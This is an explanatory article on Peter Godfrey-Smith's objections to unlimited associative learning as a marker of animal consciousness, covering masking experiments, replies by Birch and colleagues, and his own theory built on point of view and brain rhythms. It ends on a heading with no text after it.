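# Peter Godfrey-Smith on learning as a marker of consciousness

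## What is unlimited associative learning, and why might it show that an animal is conscious?

Unlimited associative learning (UAL) is the ability to link almost any new combination of sights, sounds, smells and actions to good or bad outcomes, across gaps in time, and to revise the link when the outcomes change. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed that this kind of learning marks the evolutionary transition to conscious life, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch has since developed the idea with them. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, replied in 2021 that UAL may mark a new cognitive capacity rather than the arrival of experience.

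In this debate, consciousness means felt experience, which Birch and Godfrey-Smith also call sentience. It doesn't require language or reflection on one's own thoughts. In *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, Birch (2019) contrasts a ball flying across a field with the dog that chases it. There is something it is like to be the dog, but not the ball.

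The science of human consciousness depends on people reporting what they experience, which animals cannot do. In other mammals, researchers can at least look for brain mechanisms like ours in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Fish, insects and octopuses have no cortex, but that doesn't show whether they have experiences, because experiences could depend on different mechanisms. Behaviour can also mislead. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points out that learned avoidance, which in people often involves felt pain, also occurs in rat spinal cords cut off from the brain and in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Learning therefore has to be of a more demanding kind to count as evidence of experience.

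### From conditioning to unlimited learning

Associative learning has two classic forms. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. If a buzzer repeatedly sounds before food arrives, the buzzer alone soon makes the animal salivate. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus, because it causes salivation without training, and the buzzer the conditioned stimulus. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the animal learns what its own action brings, such as food from pressing a lever. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, note that the two usually occur together, since an animal pressing a lever also learns about the lever. In both forms, the animal learns when an outcome surprises it, so a reward it already fully expects produces no new learning.

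Many simple animals can do this much. Bronfman and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that the sea slug *Aplysia* can only strengthen or weaken reflexes it already has. The nematode *C. elegans* can link separate features to a reward, but no one has shown that it can learn about a combination of features as such.

UAL goes further in four ways, and an imaginary reef fish that eats shrimps can illustrate all of them. Blue shrimps are safe to eat and so are banded ones, but a newly arrived kind that is both blue and banded shares its burrow with an eel that bites.

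- **New compound stimuli.** The fish learns to avoid shrimps that are blue and banded while still eating those that are only one or the other. It had no reflex about the combination and no history with it.
- **Trace conditioning.** The shrimp slips out of sight, and the eel strikes several seconds later. The fish still connects the two, although the shrimp had gone by the time the bite came.
- **Second-order conditioning.** These shrimps tend to appear next to a frilled sponge. The fish begins to avoid the sponge, where no eel has ever bitten it, because the sponge predicts the shrimp and the shrimp predicts the bite. Such links can build into long chains.
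- **Revaluation.** The eels leave the reef. After a few safe meals the fish hunts the blue banded shrimps again.

In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) count five features because they list novelty and compoundness separately. They explain in a footnote that the definition in the 2019 book listed only compound stimuli, novel stimuli and second-order conditioning, and that the book discussed the other two features as essential attributes. "Unlimited" means that there are more possible associations than any real animal could form in its lifetime, not that the learning is free of all constraint.

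The authors also predict that these abilities occur together. They should tend to develop together in young animals, species with one should be more likely to have the others, and brain damage that impairs one should impair others. For instance, damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so it should also impair second-order conditioning and learning about new compound stimuli. If the abilities were distributed independently across species, there would be little reason to treat UAL as a single capacity, let alone as a marker of consciousness.

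### From learning to experience

The inference to consciousness is modelled on research into the origin of life. Biologists do not agree on what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that together suffice for it: a boundary, metabolism, stability, stored information, internal regulation, growth, reproduction and death. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single capacity that could exist only if systems with the whole list existed too. He proposed unlimited heredity, the power to found lineages that vary without practical limit, and John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry later refined the idea. Wherever unlimited heredity occurs, the transition to life has already happened. Viruses have it without being clearly alive, but they depend on living hosts, so a world containing only viruses is impossible.

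Birch and colleagues call such a capacity a transition marker. To apply the method to consciousness, they first list eight capacities that most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for experience in a living organism. They then argue that UAL requires all eight, and conclude that a living animal with UAL is conscious. The list below gives each capacity and their reason for thinking that UAL requires it.

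| Capacity | What it amounts to | Why UAL needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility | Perception, memory and evaluation pool their information and send it back out to many systems | To combine information from several senses |
| Binding | The animal perceives whole objects, not loose features | To build compound stimuli |
| Selective attention | Some stimuli stand out and others drop away | To pick the compound out from its background |
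| Intentionality | The animal represents the world and its own body | To store a link between things, it must represent them |
| Integration over time | Information lasts from one moment to the next | To learn chains of associations |
| Evaluation | Outcomes count as good or bad | Without it, reward and punishment have no effect |
| Agency and embodiment | The animal selects actions and has a body to act with | To learn what actions bring |
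| Self–other distinction | The animal separates the effects of its own movements from outside events | To avoid confusing the two as it learns |

Someone could reject either step of this argument. They might deny that the eight features suffice for experience, or doubt that UAL needs all of them, at least in more than a rudimentary form. The authors claim only that UAL needs "some basic form" of each, and the more basic the form, the less obvious it is that an animal with all eight has experiences. They also claim sufficiency only for living organisms under the actual laws of nature, which sets aside imaginary zombies and, for the moment, machines.

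The 2020 version makes a weaker claim than its predecessor. Bronfman and colleagues held that seven features were individually necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal consciousness. Birch and colleagues drop the claim of necessity and treat UAL as a positive marker. Its presence is evidence of consciousness, but its absence is not evidence against it, because a creature might have experiences and yet learn in only a limited way. The marker therefore gives only a "no later than" date for the origin of consciousness.

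Ginsburg and Jablonka's book attributes UAL to "all vertebrates, many arthropods and some cephalopod molluscs". The 2020 paper is slightly more cautious, attributing it to most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies) and the group of cephalopods that includes octopus, squid and cuttlefish. If that is right, consciousness arose at least three times, first in the Cambrian period, a little over 500 million years ago. The authors conjecture that nematodes, annelid worms and sea slugs lack UAL, but stress that few species in these groups have been properly tested.

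The evidence for the animals on the list is patchy as well. Honey bees can learn about new compound visual patterns and can do second-order conditioning with smells. When Birch reviewed the book, nobody had checked whether they can do second-order conditioning with new compound stimuli, which UAL requires. The same gap existed for rats, pigeons and goldfish, which had shown the separate abilities only in separate experiments. Evidence for trace conditioning in insects has since improved. Earlier studies used odours, which may linger after the experimenter removes them, but Grover and others reported in 2022 that fruit flies can bridge gaps of up to 20 seconds with visual cues.

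### What people can learn without awareness

Only people can report what they experienced, so researchers have to test the link between UAL and consciousness on people. Birch and colleagues predict that anything which prevents someone from experiencing a stimulus will also prevent UAL about it, but will still allow simpler learning. The usual method is masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that the person reports seeing only the second.

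Simple learning seems possible without awareness, at least for fear. Lipp and others (2014) flashed pictures, including one of a wallaby, too briefly for people to notice, and gave an electric shock as each picture ended. The pictures came to produce a fear response in the skin. As Birch observes, some of these stimuli were new and compound, so the experiment comes close to UAL, but it involved no second-order conditioning. Other fear studies suggest the opposite. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, found conditioned skin responses in the 16 participants who could report which stimulus predicted the shock, but not in the 18 who could not. Conditioning of the startle reflex did not depend on this awareness. So whether fear learning appears to require awareness can depend on which bodily response the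 experimenter measures.

Trace conditioning has been studied the longest. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at the eye to teach them to blink at the tone. In the delay version, the tone was still sounding when the puff came, while in the trace version the puff came about a second after the tone ended. A distracting task, such as watching a film, left some participants unable to say afterwards how the tone and puff were related. These people still learned in the delay version, but not in the trace version. Patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage showed the same pattern. Clark, Manns and Squire reviewed this work in 2002.

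Birch reports that two later teams replicated the trace result, though one of them found that delay conditioning also depended on awareness, and some critics think all human associative learning does. Other results count against the trace finding itself. *Fishnition*, a paper on fish cognition, cites successful trace conditioning with a masked stimulus and in patients in a vegetative state, and another team reported it in sleeping people. A further difficulty is that the distracted participants did not know how the tone and the puff were connected, but they presumably still heard the tone and felt the puff. UAL is supposed to require experience of the stimulus, which is different from knowing about that connection.

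Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, designed their experiments around this distinction. Participants responded to a target on the left or right of a screen just after an arrow appeared, either visible or hidden by a mask. In one block the arrow pointed to the target's side on 75% of trials; in another it did so on only 25%, so it was best to expect the target on the opposite side. Masked arrows still sped up or slowed down responses, but only people who saw the arrows adjusted when the relationship reversed. A second experiment, which measured eye movements, varied the arrow's reliability between 50%, 69% and 88%, and again only those who saw the arrows adapted. This is good evidence that rapid revision of a learned link needs awareness of the cue, or at least benefits greatly from it. The experiments don't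 show whether people could do the same unconsciously over thousands of trials.

The most difficult results for the proposal come from studies of instrumental learning. A well-known 2008 study by Pessiglione and others reported that people could learn from rewards and punishments which response to make to symbols they never consciously saw. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, used a more sensitive version of that design and concluded that the learning requires awareness. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a registered replication in 2023 also failed to reproduce the original effect. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*,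 found that people could not respond even to symbols they had already learned about once those symbols were hidden from awareness. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, did report unconscious learning, provided that people attended to the hidden cue, but the recent evidence favours the view that awareness is necessary.

Participants in Skora's studies had to respond to only one feature, shape. *The value of consciousness*, a 2025 paper, concludes that non-compound instrumental learning also depends on experience. If so, Ginsburg and Jablonka may have set their bar higher than necessary. UAL can still serve as a positive marker, because lacking it was never meant to rule out consciousness. But we can't simply assume the result holds for other creatures, since some avoidance learning occurs even in severed rat spinal cords. Learning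 that needs awareness in people may occur without it in a different system, and that worry applies to UAL as much as to simpler forms of learning.

When Birch wrote the review in 2019, no one had done the crucial experiment, which would test the full UAL package on stimuli that people do not consciously perceive. The evidence above covers only parts of the package, so Birch called the hypothesis "very tentative."

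### Birch's facilitation hypothesis

Birch's own method relies less on theory and more on testing. Its working assumption, the facilitation hypothesis, is that perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously makes a cluster of cognitive abilities possible or easier in relation to that stimulus. Birch offers three candidates for the cluster: trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning of the sort Travers and colleagues studied, and cross-modal learning, which connects what an animal perceives through different senses. The evidence is weakest for cross-modal learning. One team reported in 2018 that people could learn links between sounds and pictures while unaware of both, although some participants may have heard the sounds without recognising them as words.

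Researchers would first establish which abilities conscious perception helps in people, then look for the same abilities in other animals, such as bees. Next they would try to mask a stimulus from the bee and see which abilities were affected. If the procedure abolished trace conditioning, rapid reversal and cross-modal learning together but left simple conditioning intact, as masking is thought to do in people, that would be evidence both that the procedure had hidden the stimulus from the bee's experience and that the lost abilities had depended on experience. Researchers could use this pattern in place of a report of what the bee saw, which a bee cannot give.

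Birch's facilitation approach overlaps a good deal with UAL, since two of its three candidate abilities are also components of UAL, and UAL's proponents also make predictions about masking in animals. The approaches differ over what a positive finding would mean. According to the UAL argument, this kind of learning requires capacities that are sufficient for consciousness, so an animal that has it is conscious. Birch's approach doesn't claim that the abilities are sufficient. Each is evidence of consciousness, as a symptom is evidence of a disease, but none is conclusive. The list could also diverge from UAL's components, because an ability comes off it if people turn out to manage it just as well unconsciously.

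The evidence on bees is far from complete. Honey bees can associate an odour with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but unlike people in the eyeblink experiments, they show no sign of learning how long the gap is. Bumblebees can time intervals of 6, 12 and 36 seconds in a different task. Bees reverse a learned association in under 100 trials, and bumblebees trained on a circular pattern of scent later prefer circular patterns by sight. When Birch wrote, nobody had tried to disable these abilities by masking the stimuli, and Birch declined to take a side on whether bees are conscious.

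### Gottlieb's objection

Both approaches are supposed to work without settling which theory of consciousness is true. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that UAL cannot do this. Even if a marker is described without reference to any theory, it may count as evidence only for people who already accept a particular theory.

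Gottlieb begins with what evidence is. That a man takes his wife's contraceptive pills makes it very probable that he is not pregnant, but it is no evidence of this, because the pills have nothing to do with it. So evidence needs an explanatory connection as well as a high probability. Write L for "the animal does trace conditioning with this stimulus" and C for "the animal consciously perceives it". L is evidence for C only if both of these hold:

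P(C | L) > k

P(C and L are explanatorily connected | C and L) > k

Here k is a threshold, which the philosopher Peter Achinstein sets at one half in his account. Gottlieb then argues that trace conditioning requires the animal to attend to the stimulus, and requires the stimulus to enter a global workspace, a shared store that sends information to many brain systems. Gottlieb thinks an animal with that capacity will also have most of the others on the list of eight. The question is then which theories posit an explanatory connection between entering the workspace and being conscious.

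Global workspace theory plainly connects access to the workspace with consciousness, since it identifies the two. Jesse Prinz's closely related theory, on which conscious perceptions are those that attention makes available to working memory, does too. Hakwan Lau's theory, on which the brain tags perceptions as real before passing them on, probably also does. Most other theories don't make this connection. On recurrent processing theory, experience arises from feedback within sensory areas, and access to the workspace is separate. On classical higher-order theories, a perception is conscious only if the animal also represents itself as having it, so a fruit fly could pass every trace-conditioning test and feel nothing. Gottlieb also finds no suitable connection in integrated information theory or in theories that place consciousness in the midbrain.

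Birch and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this objection. They say their framework is incompatible with higher-order thought theories, and answer that defenders of those theories have no convincing evidence that the extra ingredient is needed. The rest of the objection depends on two choices that a defender of UAL could resist. One is the strict account of evidence. Gottlieb concedes that if evidence only has to raise a probability, a wide range of theories might accept UAL. The other is the reduction of eight capacities to one, the global workspace. Agency, embodiment and the self–other distinction do not obviously come with a global workspace, and a theorist who thinks the workspace alone explains nothing about experience might still accept that all eight capacities together suffice.

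Even so, the objection shows that the argument relies heavily on a claimed consensus about what is sufficient for consciousness, and that consensus is weaker than the 2020 paper suggests. Gottlieb allows that evidence that counts under only two theories may be enough for deciding whether to protect bees or crabs as a precaution, but thinks it is not enough to settle the scientific question of which animals are conscious.

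## What did Godfrey-Smith object to, and how did the proposal's authors reply?

Godfrey-Smith's commentary, *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, appeared in *Biology & Philosophy* in 2021. It was one of nine commentaries on the 2020 paper in which Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka set out UAL. The three replied to all nine together in *The learning-consciousness connection* (2021), where they quote some of his phrases and paraphrase the rest. The objections below are taken from that reply.

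Godfrey-Smith doubts that learning deserves the central place UAL's proponents give it. The two sides disagree less about which animals have feelings. In a 2017 talk at New York University, *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, he said that there is probably something it feels like to be an octopus, a bee or a crab, and UAL's proponents also count bees and octopuses as conscious.

### His earlier view of learning

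In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), Godfrey-Smith asked whether the main forms of cognition evolved in a fixed order. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had pictured a tower with creatures that adapt only through natural selection on the bottom floor. The floors above hold, in order, creatures that learn by trial and error, those that try out actions in their heads, and those that use language and other social tools. Godfrey-Smith added a floor near the bottom for classical conditioning, because it needs little machinery. Suppose two neurons connect to a third, but only the first can make it fire. If the two are often active together, the weaker connection can strengthen until the second neuron can make the third fire by itself. Instrumental learning is harder to build, since the animal must register the result of its action and let that affect what it does later.

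A 2013 review of invertebrate learning fitted this order. The animals known to learn instrumentally could also learn by classical conditioning, while nematodes, annelid worms and spiders had shown only classical conditioning. Godfrey-Smith thought that the abilities beyond instrumental learning form a network rather than a tower. Bees can learn an abstract rule such as "choose the larger one", but may lack a rich idea of cause. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate. He thought the evidence suggested that these abilities had evolved separately and in different combinations, though he allowed that a single innovation might underlie several of them.

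That chapter is about stages of cognition and does not try to date the origin of experience. In the 2017 talk, Godfrey-Smith does connect learning with experience, citing early work by Ginsburg and Jablonka. But he was struck by how unevenly instrumental learning is distributed across the animal tree. It is prominent in bees, yet he knew of no good evidence for it in spiders, whose behaviour is also complex. He suggested that some land arthropods combine rich senses with rather simple ways of evaluating what happens to them. Many have short lives and a fixed set of complicated actions, so they may have little use for learning which actions benefit them. Snails and their relatives might be the reverse, with some instrumental learning but simpler eyes.

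Godfrey-Smith was tentative about this, because failing to find learning in a species is weak evidence that the species lacks it. But if sensing and evaluation can occur separately in this way, animals may have reached experience by different routes, and a spider, for example, could have a rich sensory life yet fail every test of UAL.

### A marker of what?

Birch and colleagues list Godfrey-Smith among the critics who suspect that UAL marks a new cognitive capacity rather than sentience. This could mean that an animal might have UAL and feel nothing, or that experience already existed when UAL evolved, so UAL brought a better way of learning. The second worry seems closer to Godfrey-Smith's own, given what he had said about bees and spiders.

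The reply deals with the first worry more fully where it answers other critics. It introduces what the authors call the minimal UAL architecture. A central unit forms associations and exchanges signals in both directions with units that handle the senses, movement, memory and evaluation. The model closely resembles a global workspace, but has no separate network for attention. The authors argue that this architecture is enough for experience by starting from human consciousness and removing abilities it doesn't require. People who have recovered from aphasia, a loss of language, report that they were conscious during it, and some people are conscious without having any mental imagery. If we remove language, imagery and other dispensable abilities, such as rational planning and working out what others are thinking, some version of the UAL architecture remains, and the authors claim that it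 is still enough for experience.

This argument shows that people can lack one or another of these abilities and remain conscious, but not that experience would survive the loss of all of them at once in a far smaller brain. Godfrey-Smith had made a similar point in 2017 against another argument. People can do many things unconsciously while they are conscious of something else, but he argued that it doesn't follow that an animal could do all of those things together with no experience.

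Birch and colleagues say they know of no evidence that anyone can perform the full UAL package unconsciously, and they read the partial evidence as mostly supportive. In *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, Browning and Veit (2021) note that even a clear case of unconscious UAL in a person might not refute the proposal, because that person would still have the architecture for consciousness and might not be using it consciously at that moment. They nonetheless think it "highly likely" that creatures with UAL are conscious. They are more confident than Birch was, though they agree that little evidence bears directly on the link between UAL and consciousness.

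### Acting in the moment

Godfrey-Smith asked for more attention to "an active animal's real-time response to events in the absence of learning". He had in mind a problem that animals face when they move. When a fish turns, the whole scene shifts across its eyes, and part of the scene also shifts when a predator lunges. The fish has to immediately tell the changes it caused from those it didn't, whether or not it will remember them later. This is hardest for fast animals because, as he put it, "one's rapid motions cause cascades of sensory stimuli" that arrive mixed with stimuli from outside events.

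Birch and colleagues accept that this matters. They reply that UAL already requires it, since distinguishing self from other is one of the eight capacities on their list.

That answers the objection that UAL leaves out the self–other distinction, but not the claim that the distinction matters more than the learning. If UAL requires the distinction but not the reverse, some animals may have the distinction without UAL, and it may be much older. The proposal's authors can accept this, because they never treated a lack of UAL as evidence against consciousness. But then their test can't show whether the animals that interest Godfrey-Smith, which move quickly, sense richly and learn little, are conscious.

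Godfrey-Smith had noticed a difficulty with his own candidate too. In the notes to the 2017 talk, he points out that even nematodes have a circuit that allows for their own movements. So either a bare ability to register self-caused sensation is not enough for experience, or nematodes are conscious. The emphasis on rapid motion may help, since it requires something more demanding than the worm's circuit, but then he has to say how much more demanding. UAL's proponents face the same problem when they say that UAL needs only a basic form of each capacity.

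The talk also contains a point in UAL's favour. Godfrey-Smith suggests that very simple instrumental learning, which only changes when and where an animal produces a fixed behaviour, might not require the animal to register its own agency. He refers to Jablonka and the philosopher Colin Allen on the importance of "open-ended" learning. If he is right, we can infer more about an animal from open-ended learning than from instrumental learning in general, which is part of the case for UAL.

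### Which came first, the architecture or the learning?

Godfrey-Smith also wrote that "attention, binding, integration and so on have roles that outrun UAL". Birch and colleagues ask, "Outrun how?", and agree with him on one reading. They think natural selection for UAL at least partly drove the evolution of the architecture behind it, and that a lineage with this architecture could then also use it for other things, such as telling stimuli apart in real time.

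They also concede that in a young animal, binding and selective attention may develop early and serve other purposes before the animal is capable of UAL, which also needs long-term memory. But they limit this concession to the growth of the individual, which they say does not repeat evolution in this case. They still hold that selection for learning helped to build the system as it evolved.

Godfrey-Smith's remark is a stronger objection if it concerns evolution. Attention and binding may have evolved because a moving animal needed them to act well from one second to the next, and open-ended learning may have used them only later. The reply offers no evidence against that order. The phrase "at least partly" is even compatible with it, since an architecture can evolve under several pressures.

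Browning and Veit set out the same two possibilities and complain that Ginsburg and Jablonka's book doesn't make clear which one they favour. The choice matters for lineages that lose UAL. Ginsburg and Jablonka expect such a lineage to eventually lose consciousness too, because the machinery takes a lot of resources to maintain and would no longer be useful enough to justify them. If the machinery also guides action in the moment, there is no reason to expect this.

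### Two related complaints about point of view

In *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, Irvine (2021) argues that the eight capacities divide into two groups. Those in one group correspond so closely to kinds of learning that UAL partly just restates them. Learning about compound stimuli tests for binding, trace conditioning tests for integration over time, and learning from reward tests for an evaluative system. This is awkward for Ginsburg and Jablonka, who had criticised other approaches for merely restating what consciousness requires.

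The remaining capacities are intentionality, agency, embodiment and the self–other distinction. Irvine thinks they amount to an animal representing itself, from its own position, as a body acting in space. Tests of learning are a poor guide to this. Trace conditioning can show that an animal retains information for several seconds, but not that it can choose its actions on the spot, with a complicated body, while the scene keeps changing. Irvine would track these abilities with a different marker and with experiments on decision-making and the control of action. This is close to Godfrey-Smith's objection, but researchers could act on it. Irvine doesn't think the split is a disaster, and suggests that it might even reveal different evolutionary routes to consciousness, or different types of it.

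In another commentary, David Rudrauf and Kenneth Williford say that the list should include three-dimensional projective geometry, roughly the geometry of how a space appears from a viewpoint. UAL does not require it, which they count as a defect in the marker. Birch and colleagues find the suggestion too centred on vision. An animal that could not represent itself in three-dimensional space might still consciously smell and touch things, and researchers can look for UAL even in animals without sophisticated distance vision.

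This is a good answer to Rudrauf and Williford. It is a much weaker answer to Irvine and Godfrey-Smith, since an animal that finds its way by touch also has to distinguish what it touches from what touches it. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that Godfrey-Smith's version of the point is less centred on vision, and they rely on the answer that UAL already includes the self–other distinction. They don't discuss Irvine's question, which is whether tests of UAL are a good way to detect that distinction.

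The new architecture may help a little, because it shows how units for sensing, movement and evaluation could work as one system. In *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness*, Halina, Harrison and Klein argue that the UAL approach needs to commit to claims of this sort about mechanisms. Without them, they say, it cannot distinguish a real cluster of properties from a loose collection, and it gives no guidance on important borderline cases.

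### Marker or landmark?

According to the reply, Godfrey-Smith suggests that UAL may be a transition marker without being an evolutionary "landmark". A transition marker only has to show that a transition has taken place, whereas a landmark, in his sense, is an innovation that itself drove major evolutionary change.

The change in question is the Cambrian explosion, which began about 540 million years ago, when animals with legs, claws and sophisticated eyes appear rather suddenly in the fossil record. In Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, learning helped to cause this. Limited associative learning began in animals with very simple brains during the preceding period, the Ediacaran. Animals that could learn behaved differently, which changed the evolutionary pressures on their own bodies and on the species they interacted with. As learning became richer, these interactions sped up, with predators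 and prey driving each other's evolution. UAL then had further effects, including the evolution of forgetting and a more sophisticated stress response.

Godfrey-Smith's alternative emphasizes action. An animal that can tell its own movements from those of other animals is immediately better at hunting and escaping, and this benefit may have done more to drive the Cambrian explosion than any benefit to learning. Birch and colleagues reply, "That could be right". They had already conceded in their 2020 paper that no experiment can test the assumption that associative learning drove the explosion.

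This is the clearest concession in their reply, but it doesn't support Godfrey-Smith's alternative, which can't be tested by rerunning the Cambrian either. The authors think bioinformatic methods could test some of the links they predict between learning, forgetting and stress. Jon Mallatt, another commentator, is sceptical. Even if the tests succeeded, they would show only that these traits evolved together, not that learning drove the Cambrian explosion.

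The timing of early learning is ambiguous evidence. Godfrey-Smith estimated in 2018 that classical conditioning is about 600 million years old if it evolved only once among animals with left and right sides. Yet Ediacaran animals seem to have behaved very simply, and no known fossils from the time have legs or claws. So basic associative learning may have existed for tens of millions of years before the Cambrian explosion. Ginsburg and Jablonka can say that learning had to become richer first, while Godfrey-Smith can say that animals still lacked fast, well-controlled action. The early date is itself in doubt if conditioning evolved several times, which he thought possible.

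Browning and Veit are convinced that UAL is a sign of consciousness, but they find the claim that UAL drove its emergence more controversial. UAL can therefore still be a sign of consciousness even if Godfrey-Smith is right about the landmark question. If selection for UAL produced consciousness, the two should have appeared at about the same time. Otherwise, consciousness could be far older than UAL.

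### A dimmer switch

Birch and colleagues come closest to Godfrey-Smith's view in a passage that doesn't mention him. They say that evolutionary transitions are bound to have grey areas, and give the origin of life as an example. Gánti's model of a minimal living system contains a molecule that copies itself and a membrane that encloses everything. Whether the system would be alive without the molecule, or the molecule alive on a bare rock without a membrane, depends on one's theory of life. They therefore prefer to picture a dimmer switch rather than a bulb that is either on or off, and they suspect that "something similar" is true of consciousness.

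Godfrey-Smith also argues for gradualism in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021). Complex traits do not appear all at once, so if materialism is true, felt experience must have arisen gradually too. The marker does not require a sharp transition. Browning and Veit describe a transition marker as showing that a system has passed the point where everyone can agree the transition has occurred, which may be well after experience began to emerge.

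The dimmer switch idea does, however, cast doubt on the claim that consciousness arose at least three times. That claim counts the separate origins of UAL in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. Godfrey-Smith noted in 2017 that the earlier experience appeared in animal evolution, the fewer separate origins it is likely to have, even if its more sophisticated forms arose many times. If the common ancestor of those three groups already had some dim experience, consciousness may have begun only once, even though UAL arose three times. In *Living and Experiencing*, their response to commentaries on a 2022 article of theirs, Jablonka and Ginsburg discuss UAL as a marker of "a complex form of sentience" and consider what its precursors might have been.

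## What does Godfrey-Smith look for instead of learning?

Godfrey-Smith calls his own theory of experience the neural dynamics of subjectivity, or NDS. He thinks animals have experiences partly because they evolved to sense and act from a point of view, and partly because of the electrical activity of their nervous systems. Learning has no special role in the theory. He outlined NDS in a 2023 talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, where he admitted he was unsure how these two ideas fit together.

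### A point of view

All living cells sense their surroundings and respond to them, so Godfrey-Smith grants even bacteria a very thin point of view, though he doesn't think this makes them conscious. Nervous systems let animals do this with bodies of many cells, and he assumes their early role was largely to coordinate movement. *Hydra*, a small relative of the jellyfish, has four separate nerve nets with different functions, and little seems to integrate them.

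More changed when animals with left and right sides evolved, especially in the Cambrian, when hunting and vision became important. These animals have to deal with reafference, the effect of an animal's own actions on its senses, which Godfrey-Smith had stressed in his objections to UAL. Suppose a crab turns 10 degrees to the left. The background shifts 10 degrees to the right across its eyes, but the image of a nearby fish shifts 14 degrees. If the crab's nervous system registers the turn as it happens, it can subtract 10 degrees from both shifts, which leaves the 4 degrees caused by the fish's own movement.

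Movement also gives an animal information. A nematode sweeps its head from side to side and steers by how the strength of a smell changes. Godfrey-Smith argues that once a nervous system interprets its senses in light of what the body is doing, it is already keeping track of self and other. Nobody has yet found circuits that do this in jellyfish and their relatives, though he thinks the species that swim may have them.

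He also denies that experience has a biological function of its own. In his view, when evolution produces something that acts the way animals do, it has produced something with a point of view, and we don't need to look for a further benefit. He thinks working memory and thoughts about one's own mind came later and changed experience without creating it. He doesn't say whether UAL is one of these later additions, but his reasoning is compatible with that.

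### Acting without finding out what happened

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), Godfrey-Smith comments on the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Both think that the biology of brains matters to consciousness. Seth also favours predictive processing, the theory that a brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory input and corrects its wrong guesses. In ambitious versions of the theory, everything an animal does serves to make its input less surprising. Godfrey-Smith thinks the theory may be a good account of perception in complex animals but a bad account of action.

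Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a male funnel-web spider, which spends nearly all its life in a den, ambushing prey. Staying there would minimise surprises, but no female will come to him, so he has to go out into an unpredictable world to mate. Natural selection favours the males that take the risk. Godfrey-Smith makes a different point with corals, many of which release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once. The release succeeds only if other corals of the same species do it at the same time, and a coral never finds out whether it timed the release well. Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception and prediction serve action, rather than the other way round.

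The commentary does not discuss UAL, so any connection with his 2021 objection is an inference. The coral example shows that natural selection can improve an action even when the individual never registers the result, so an organism can act well without learning. This fits his request for more attention to how animals act when they aren't learning. But it doesn't show that organisms that act this way have experiences. Few people think corals are conscious, and someone could just as well use them to argue that acting well without learning requires no experience.

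### Experience as a whole

A driver on a familiar road spends the journey planning the next day, then realises that several miles have gone by unnoticed. Philosophers often use this example from David Armstrong to argue that a lot of competent behaviour is unconscious. Some scientists think that only one thing can be in consciousness at a time, so on their view the driver can't have experienced the road.

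Godfrey-Smith disagrees. The driver is attending to the plans, but the road, the hard seat, hunger and mood also affect what it feels like to be the driver at that moment. Godfrey-Smith calls the total an experiential profile, and attention makes part of it more prominent.

He bases this on his own experience and accepts that he could be mistaken. Quiet music and the words on his screen seem present together, but he might be switching between them too fast to notice. He also suspects that some people's attention is more absorbing than his.

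Godfrey-Smith thinks that some of what a person feels may be gone almost immediately, before they could remember or report it. Someone who denies seeing a masked picture might therefore have felt something when it appeared. He doesn't apply this to UAL, but if he is right, the experiments on learning without awareness become harder to interpret, whichever side they seem to support. Apparently unconscious learning could be learning about something the person briefly felt. And people could fail to learn about a masked picture because the information never reached memory, even though they experienced the picture.

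### Networks and rhythms

Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on the combination of two kinds of activity in nervous systems, the firing of neurons and slower, more diffuse electrical rhythms. Neurons communicate mainly by firing, which releases chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire, so the cells form a network. The rhythms arise as charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of many cells. Electrodes on the scalp can detect these rhythms, some of which span large parts of the brain. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), Godfrey-Smith explains that the rhythms and the firing affect each other but are partly distinct.

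Godfrey-Smith bases his connection between rhythms and feeling on experiential profiles. A brain is active before any stimulus arrives. What an animal sees and touches, and what its body is doing, all modify the same large-scale activity, so the brain's state at any moment reflects all of them together. He describes experience as similar. He notes that Ginsburg and Jablonka made a related point in their 2019 book, so this part of his theory is compatible with theirs.

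The similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the activity produces the experience, since the weather over a continent also responds to many influences at once. Godfrey-Smith worries that his account may make things look too easy, because human brains have to work to match colours with the right shapes and sometimes fail. He suggests that simpler animals may have broad experiences without such distinct features, "more of a multi-faceted wash".

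He does not think the rhythms are an incidental feature of the material. The biologist Gáspár Jékely has described a possible forerunner of nervous systems, a "chemical brain" in which cells release many kinds of small molecules that act on any cell with the right receptor. Such a system could send specific messages, but only as fast as the molecules diffuse. Godfrey-Smith expects it would also have less coherent large-scale rhythms, and so would do different things from a brain like ours.

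### What the fruit flies did

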